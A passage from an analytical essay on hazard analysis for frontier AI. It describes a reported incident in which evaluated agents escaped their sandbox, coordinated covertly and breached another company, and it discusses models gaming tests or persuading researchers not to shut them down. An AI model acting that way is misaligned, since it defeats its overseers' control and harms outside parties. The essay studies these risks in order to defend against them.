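
The table compares these events with the eight hazards. The matches are judgements, and another reader might make some of them differently.

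| Event | Closest hazard | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Very capable models ran with reduced safeguards | H-4 | Good |
| OpenAI did not detect and stop the agents in time | H-6 | Good |
| Agents entered systems they had no permission to use | H-1 | Partial, because H-1 concerns excessive permissions and not escape |
| Agents coordinated through an unauthorised channel | None | Absent |
| Agents broke into another company | None | Absent |
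| Anthropic misconfigured its evaluations | H-4 | Only in general terms |

The break-in is absent because the study's list of losses includes harm to Hugging Face only if it also damages the AI company's finances, reputation or legal standing. If the list had included "harm to people or organisations outside the company", the analysts would probably have written a hazard such as "An agent can act on outside systems without authorisation". Inverting that hazard would have given a constraint that directly covers the July incident.

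The analysts left out coordination between agents at a later step, when they simplified. The study's description of the company mentions that agents may communicate with each other to get around restrictions, and that sandboxes may be misconfigured. But the control structure contains only one agent, and none of the eight hazards refers to either problem. A year earlier, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* had listed unauthorised communication channels as a hazard for an AI agent.

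The study is about everyday coding, but the incidents happened during evaluations. OpenAI has described a case closer to the study's scenario, in which a model took unwanted actions during long sessions of internal use. OpenAI replayed some of these sessions with new monitoring, which caught considerably more of the actions. The company judged all the actions the monitoring missed to be low severity.

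H-6 fits the July incident because $t_{\text{detect}}$ in the inequality above was too long. Its wording suggests that the agents were too fast for people to stop, but $t_{\text{harm}}$ was over a day. Business Today reports that OpenAI replayed the incident with its new monitoring, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay is weak evidence about future incidents, since OpenAI already knew what the monitoring had to find. The September alert is better evidence, but it is a single case, and incidents that the monitoring misses may never become public.

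OpenAI explains that it had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and large reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the highest-risk work. The July incident came from evaluations. OpenAI had all the operational data that Carlucci and colleagues lacked, yet it still monitored mainly other activities. A ranking based on public documents would hardly have been more reliable.

### Why a broad match proves little

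The study appeared before OpenAI disclosed the incident, so hindsight could not have shaped its list of hazards, as it could have in many comparisons of hazard analyses. Hindsight can still bias how people match the list to the incident, because they now know both and broad hazards are easy to match.

Let $M$ mean that a hazard list matches an incident. How much the match says in favour of the analysis depends on the ratio

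$$\frac{P(M\mid\text{good analysis})}{P(M\mid\text{poor analysis})}.$$

For H-4, both probabilities are close to 1, because after almost any AI incident one can say that the safeguards did not match the model. The ratio is then also close to 1, and the match is almost worthless as evidence. A specific hazard, such as "Agents under evaluation communicate through an unmonitored channel", is different. If 30% of good analyses and 3% of poor ones contained it, a match would favour a good analysis by ten to one. (These percentages are invented.)

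H-4 is nearly as vague as "Aircraft experiences unsafe flight", which Leveson and Thomas reject in their handbook. It can still be useful as a heading if analysts split it into sub-hazards that someone can check. For example, the sub-hazard "A model runs with reduced safeguards in an environment that can reach the internet" would have given OpenAI something to test before the evaluations began.

Several of the study's sources had also already reported that agents sometimes get around restrictions, so a match as general as "weak safeguards" is little evidence that the list predicted the incidents.

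People also disagree about what kind of hazard the incident revealed. In Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, Heidy Khlaaf, who led the work on the Codex hazard analysis, objects to the phrase "loss of human control" because, in her view, the models were pursuing a task that OpenAI had given them, with a faulty reward function and the access they needed. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security. These descriptions are compatible, but they suggest different constraints. The company must change what training rewards if the reward is the problem, and limit what any model can reach, however well trained, if containment is. A limit on access, like a safety filter, works even when the reward is wrong.

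### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks. According to Carlucci and colleagues, these include risks from a company's internal use of its models, such as a model that circumvents oversight. Companies must also report safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires developers to evaluate and reduce "systemic risks". According to the study, neither the law nor the code defines loss of control precisely enough for regulators to apply it consistently, and AI regulation generally doesn't require the operational figures that would reveal drift.

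OpenAI (2026) published its response to both sets of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May, the same month that the behaviour behind the July incident emerged. The framework applies to released models and "in some cases" to internal ones, where they might circumvent oversight. The main model in the July incident was internal, so it is unclear whether the framework covered it. Either way, the company had a published process for assessing risks and still did not act on the warning signs in time.

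In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements that depend on what a model can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). The Standard reports that the company wants independent assessment of the most capable models and mandatory reporting of serious incidents, and that it had previously declined to support some of these measures.

### Safety cases before training

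A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it in terms of deployment in a given context. OpenAI proposed something similar on 28 September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run with reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because the abilities of each new model are hard to foresee.

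The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the proposed measures, which include better sandboxes, tamper-proof records of what agents do, and alerts that automatically pause a run. A safety case would also have to state which hazards these safeguards address. The guidelines do not cover internal deployment, the setting that Carlucci and colleagues analysed. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubts that the guidelines are sufficient but thinks they would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them.

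By November, OpenAI had adopted part of the proposal as an internal rule. Raj reports that every research job that uses a model as an agent must now have an approved safety case. OpenAI has not made clear how detailed the safety case must be, and a case written for thousands of similar jobs could easily become a formality.

OpenAI also adopted a much more specific constraint, that a model in frontier training must have no live internet access. After the September incident it paused the training of its most capable models, and The Insider reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. OpenAI now considers this isolation the responsible way to train frontier models, and it tests the isolation by having its strongest models try to break out. The constraint is easier to check than H-4, and if the isolation holds, it also covers means of escape that nobody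 has thought of.

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed a version of the H-4 constraint for the whole industry. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building models above an agreed level of capability. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor the model's behaviour.

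This requires a measure of capability, which the study's constraint lacked. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, together with other evaluations. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more dangerous while its perplexity stayed the same. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. Outsiders also cannot verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code.

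## Can a hazard list for general-purpose AI be complete?

Because people use a general-purpose model for so many different things, anyone who analyses one must repeatedly choose between broad coverage and testability. Of the eight hazards that Carlucci and colleagues listed for a coding agent, H-4 fits almost any AI incident, but nobody can test it. OpenAI's rule that a model in frontier training must have no live internet access is easy to test, but it does nothing to stop a chatbot from giving a patient dangerous advice.

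### Broad hazards and checkable hazards

Suppose an analyst wants to cover the harm a chatbot could do with medical advice. The hazard could have any of these wordings:

| Hazard | What it covers | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The model causes harm | Everything | Nobody can until the harm has happened |
| The model gives medical advice that harms the patient | All harmful medical advice | Doctors judge a sample of answers and sometimes disagree |
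| The model recommends more than the maximum daily dose of a drug | Overdoses | Software compares two numbers |

The last wording doesn't cover two drugs that are dangerous together when each dose is within its limit. The analyst can add a hazard for such pairs, but the list still won't cover a patient whose kidneys can't clear a normal dose.

Let $H$ be the set of all the ways the model could cause harm, and let $h_1,\dots,h_k$ be the ways covered by the specific hazards on the list. Then

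$$H=h_1\cup h_2\cup\dots\cup h_k\cup R,$$

where $R$ is whatever the list leaves out. Engineers can test for each $h_i$, but the list is complete only if $R$ is empty, and no test of the listed hazards can establish that.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) explains why the broad wording is hard to test. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the world, so a precise definition needs a very detailed model of the world. One could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but that requires a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. People also disagree about whether some outcomes count as harm.

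In their handbook, Leveson and Thomas ban the words "unsafe", "unintended" and "accidental" in hazard descriptions. This is awkward for AI safety, where such words are common. The International AI Safety Report of 2025, for example, groups unreliability, bias and loss of control as malfunctions that can lead to "unintended harm". This description doesn't specify a state that an engineer could prevent, though it may be fine as a chapter heading.

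Broad wordings also cover less in practice than in theory. Leveson and Thomas describe analysts who wrote hazards such as "Aircraft experiences an unsafe state", then struggled with the rest of the analysis and missed important cases. Very long lists, on the other hand, make it harder for reviewers to notice what is missing. Starting with a few broad hazards and splitting them helps with both problems, but the sub-hazards may not cover all of the original hazard, so $R$ reappears among the sub-hazards.

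Some hazards are checkable and also cover every cause, including causes nobody foresaw. In one of the handbook's examples, a Navy pilot on a planned test tried to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft in front. An antenna was in the way, so the software substituted a live missile that was in a better position. Apparently nobody knew that the software could do this. But anyone could have written the hazard "An aircraft fires a live missile at a friendly aircraft", which covers this cause and every other.

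The ban on internet access during training works in the same way. Hazards and constraints of this kind cover unforeseen causes of a given loss, but not other losses. This limitation matters more for a model that people consult about medicine, law, software and marriage than for a fighter aircraft, which can cause only a limited range of losses.

### No fixed operating domain

SMIRK's developers could describe its operating domain in a few sentences, including the number of pedestrians. Nobody can do this for a general-purpose model. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) raised an early version of this problem, noting that engineers define the correctness of traditional software relative to a fixed and known machine, whereas the designers of an AI system know only part of the environment it will work in.

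Analysts listing the hazards of a current model don't fully know the system. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that a model's capabilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools and other software they connect to it. They add that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature.

The best reply is to analyse a deployment instead of the model. The clinic's assistant has known users, data and tools, so an analyst can list its commands and work through them one by one. This also fits the view of safety that Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology takes from Leveson. His *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) treats safety as an emergent property that arises from how the parts of a system interact, so on this view a model by itself is neither safe nor unsafe.

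The reply works well for the clinic but less well for a public chatbot. Someone who asks a chatbot about drug doses is using it as a medical system without telling anyone. Some hazards also don't appear in the analysis of any single deployment. If 5,000 clinics use the same model and an update makes it misread dates, each clinic might rate this as a few missed appointments, even though all 5,000 would have the problem at once.

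Developers can also restrict an assistant's tools and uses. If the assistant can only send invitations, the analyst has only one command to examine, and removing a tool eliminates hazards that nobody has thought of. But every restriction makes the assistant less useful, and its text can still cause harm because people act on what they read.

A restriction can even be dangerous. Thrust reversers slow a plane after touchdown, and Leveson and Thomas describe software that keeps pilots from activating them in flight. On a very wet runway, the software did not detect that one plane had landed, so the pilots couldn't use the reversers and the plane ran off the end of the runway.

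### Abilities and versions that arrive later

A hazard list can be out of date on the day the model is released. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers may test a model with less computing time, fewer attempts and weaker tools than its users will later have. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, whose users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation beforehand.

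Constraints of the "if it occurs" kind help when a hazard list is incomplete. An analyst can write "If anyone discovers a dangerous ability after release, the developer must be able to restrict access within 24 hours" without predicting which ability that will be. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) similarly recommends that AI companies prepare for emergencies such as a leaked model or one that gets out onto the internet. However, someone still has to notice the ability, and that person may exploit it instead of reporting it. Developers also can't satisfy the constraint for models that anyone can download, because they can't take back the copies.

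A new version can add hazards to a system that analysts had covered well, as Waymo's August 2025 release did around school buses, so analysts should repeat the analysis. Koessler and Schuett suggest reviewing lists of risks every three or six months. But a company that releases a version every six weeks would release about four between six-month reviews, so a new version or a new tool should also trigger a review.

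Ziosi and colleagues want companies to record the scope, assumptions and methods behind each list of risks, and how the list changes over time. These records make a repeat analysis easier, because a reviewer can check which old assumptions the new version breaks.

They also warn against judging each model only by how much risk it adds to an earlier one. If each version is 10% riskier than the last and the company accepts each increase as small, the risk nearly doubles after seven versions, since $1.1^7\approx1.95$. A review should therefore also compare the new version's risk with a fixed limit.

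### People and models that search for the gaps

A hazard list that is 99% complete may offer very little protection against attackers, because they look for the hazards it omits. Suppose a model has 100 equally common ways of producing something dangerous and the developer has blocked 99 of them. Someone who stumbles on one at random will be blocked 99% of the time, but an attacker who can keep trying will eventually find the open one and may then publish it. Dalrymple and colleagues add that an attacker may be better at finding dangerous inputs than the company's testers.

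One response is to place the constraint at a step that every attack must pass through. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. These synthesisers would stop an attacker regardless of which model they used or how they worded their questions. But somebody has to list the pathogens, and a newly designed one would not be on the list.

The model might also work against its safeguards, for example by behaving well whenever it detects a test. Tests could not easily rule this out. Hazard analysis can partly address it, because the definition of a hazard already assumes a worst-case environment, and analysts can assume the worst about the model too. Koessler and Schuett propose asking how a model could take advantage of the people who test it. It might persuade a researcher not to shut it down, or act during a change of shift when nobody is watching.

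Such questions are useful, but the analysts may not think of a route that a very capable model would find. A limit on what the model can reach doesn't require anyone to think of the route, as long as the limit holds.

### Estimating what is missing

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how much a list leaves out. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and checking how many of the next catch have marks. The same method, called capture–recapture, can be applied to hazards when two teams analyse the same system separately.

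Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 35, and 20 are on both lists. (All the numbers in this part are invented unless they come from a named study.) The second team found half of the first team's 40 hazards. If it also found half of all the hazards, the total is

$$\frac{40\times35}{20}=70.$$

Together the teams found $40+35-20=55$ different hazards, so about 15 are still missing.

The calculation assumes that a hazard the first team found is no easier for the second team to find than any other. In practice, both teams will tend to find the obvious hazards and miss the obscure ones. The next table gives the average results if there are really 100 hazards:

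| Hazards | Total | Found by first team | Found by second team | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 40 | 28 (70%) | 26 (65%) | 18.2 |
| Obscure | 60 | 12 (20%) | 9 (15%) | 1.8 |
| All | 100 | 40 | 35 | 20 |

The teams would report the same numbers as before and again conclude that 15 hazards were missing, when the true figure is 45. Hazards that neither team could find would not affect the numbers.

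The FMEA and STPA analyses of the collision-avoidance system found 21 and 22 hazards, with 13 in common, according to Sulaman and colleagues' diagram. The formula gives an estimated total of about 36. The two analyses found 30 between them, so about six would be missing. But neither list contained a human error. Both analysts probably tended to overlook such errors, and the formula cannot detect omissions they share.

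The estimate also depends on how strictly someone matches the entries. In the invented example, a lenient judge who finds 25 matches would conclude that 6 hazards are missing, while a strict one who finds 15 would conclude that 33 are. The estimate will be too high if one team concentrates on privacy and the other on cyberattacks, because their lists will overlap very little.

A second method uses incidents instead of analysts. It is named after Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good. Suppose a database contains 200 incidents, and 30 of them are of a type that appears only once. Then the probability that the next incident will be of a new type is about

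$$\frac{30}{200}=15\%.$$

An incident removed at random from the database and treated as the next to arrive would be of a new type only if no remaining incident shared its type. This is true of 30 of the 200 incidents.

This method assumes that future incidents will come from the same mix as past ones, and that the database is a fair sample. Ziosi and colleagues doubt both assumptions for AI. Many databases rely on voluntary reports, so they may contain the incidents that attracted the most attention rather than the most common or most serious ones. People also won't report a type of harm they don't recognise, so this method misses such harms too.

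New models and uses also change the mix of incidents. Suppose half of next year's incidents come from uses that don't exist yet, and 40% of those are of a new type. If the old estimate of 15% holds for the other half, the probability that an incident is of a new type rises to $0.5\times15\%+0.5\times40\%=27.5\%$. None of these figures measures how severe the new incidents will be.

The result depends heavily on what counts as a type. If the only type is "the model causes harm", the database contains 200 incidents of one type, and the estimated probability of a new type is zero. If the types are so detailed that every incident is unique, the estimate is 100%. Vague categories can therefore make a list look complete, which is a good reason to check them before using the estimate.

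Both methods are still useful as warnings, since an estimate of 15 missing hazards is a good reason to keep looking. However, an estimate of zero would not be enough to justify ending the search.

### Longer lists or narrower systems

Leveson is the most optimistic about finding hazards early. In her introduction to the handbook, she writes that STPA can identify, during development, "unknown unknowns" that engineers used to discover only in operation. She also claims that her accident model omits no causes. But even a method that found every cause would cover only the losses that stakeholders had chosen to analyze.

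The handbook also advises analysts to draw the system's boundary around the parts its designers have some control over. This makes sense for an aircraft, but it puts much of what users do with a general-purpose model outside the boundary.

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, is much more sceptical about general-purpose AI. He objects that the 96 experts behind the International AI Safety Report listed risks without discussing how complete their lists were or how they chose what to include. The criticism is fair, because whoever chooses the losses determines which hazards the analysis can find. A more inclusive process would probably find more hazards, but it could not show that none were missing.

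Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. That seems too strong if "safe" means what it does for cars, since carmakers can't prove that their hazard lists are complete either. But carmakers work with a limited set of uses and have more than a century of accidents to learn from. General-purpose AI has neither advantage, which strengthens the case for narrower systems, at least where a mistake could kill someone.

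Dalrymple and colleagues cite Khlaaf for the view that the right safety specification depends on the field and context in which people use the system. On this view, a hospital and a games company would need different hazard lists for the same model. But her analysis of Codex started from the general model, so she evidently thinks general models are worth analyzing too.

Koessler and Schuett write that a classification of risks will most likely miss some, so companies should maintain at least two classifications for catastrophic risks and several for each source of risk. They "strongly recommend" such classifications but only "encourage" STPA, which takes a long time to learn and apply. They also cite the view that STPA may find different causes than other methods do, rather than more causes, which would be a reason to use them together.

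A good classification can help analysts find hazards they had missed. Koessler and Schuett discuss one that sorts global catastrophes by which system is affected, how the harm spreads, and why prevention fails. AI appeared in it only as a weapon. By combining the categories differently, Koessler and Schuett identified another possible catastrophe, in which food supplies collapse because they depend entirely on AI systems that people trust too much. Like Thomas's context table for the train doors, this method can only combine categories that someone has already thought of.

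Ziosi and colleagues find that many AI companies' safety frameworks concentrate on what models can do and tend to do, and cover how and where people deploy them less systematically. They also note that an area may have few entries in their list of open problems because nobody understands it well enough to describe its problems. Likewise, a hazard list with 50 entries on cyberattacks and one on how agents influence each other may be less complete on the second topic.

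### Guaranteed safe AI and its specifications

Some researchers want mathematical proof instead of longer lists. In the approach that Dalrymple and colleagues call guaranteed safe AI, a system has three components besides the AI itself:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which proves that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't

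For the purposes of hazard analysis, the important part is the specification. Whatever the AI does,

$$P(\text{harm})\le P(\text{specification violated})+P(\text{harm although the specification holds}).$$

The verifier limits the first term, provided the world model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for errors in the world model by assuming it is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. A guarantee over $n$ steps then holds in the real world with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 37% if $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand and 99.9% if it is one in a million.

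The second term depends on the hazards missing from the specification, and the proof doesn't reduce it. Even if a verifier proved that a chatbot never recommends more than the maximum dose of a drug, patients could still die from dangerous drug combinations.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which encodes everything that humans might want in every context. Level 3 consists of handwritten specifications for limited properties, and level 6 consists of handwritten specifications for comprehensive properties. The scale has the same trade-off as the hazard list. Engineers can write level 3 specifications now, but these leave a large remainder $R$. Level 7 would leave nothing out, but it is a full behavioural specification, and safety engineers write constraints to avoid having to produce one.

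The advocates reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage, because reviewers can criticise a written assumption more easily. The advocates also expect AI systems to help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two proposed specifications conflict. That should help, although different models may share blind spots.

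They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that a seriously dangerous AI would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. I find this less convincing, because a proof of safety has to cover every route to harm, while an AI needs to model only one.

Their most practical reply is to start with narrow tasks, such as the DNA synthesiser. For self-driving cars, they propose a detailed specification for a set of known situations and a smaller core specification that still applies outside them. Software would monitor whether the world model's assumptions still hold and switch to a backup if they don't. This deals with an incomplete model better than a single proof would, but the monitor can only check assumptions that someone has identified.

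*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) supports research on formal verification and describes a formal proof as a 100% guarantee under specified assumptions. But it cautions that current methods can't provide strong assurance about how frontier systems behave.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that programs which translate ordinary language into formal specifications usually get the grammar right but often get the meaning wrong. A proof based on such a mistranslation can create false assurance, because it is a valid proof of the wrong property. In one of the surveyed studies, blocking most of an agent's individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks.

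*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that any sound verification system has limits that more computing power can't remove, because individual cases can contain more information than the system can capture. In a cautious AI system, these limits reduce usefulness more than safety, because the system will block harmless actions that the verifier can't prove safe. But if a hazard is missing from the specification, the verifier may approve an action that causes harm.

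*Containment Verification* (2026) takes a narrower approach and tries to prove limits on an agent's actions that hold however the model behaves. The guarantee requires every effect the agent can have on the outside world to pass through a verified boundary, and it covers only properties that engineers can express in terms of the actions and the modelled state of the system. For example, a verified boundary could stop an unauthorised payment but couldn't determine whether a permitted email contained bad medical advice.

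The paper also describes how a specification could pass every check and still leave the running system unmonitored, because a safety statement can be true only because it never applies. For example, "Every email to an outsider has the user's approval" is trivially true in a model that contains no outsiders. The paper proposes checking, before the final proof, that each safety statement applies to at least one situation the system can reach. This would reveal that the model contains no outsiders, but only if someone had already written a rule about them.
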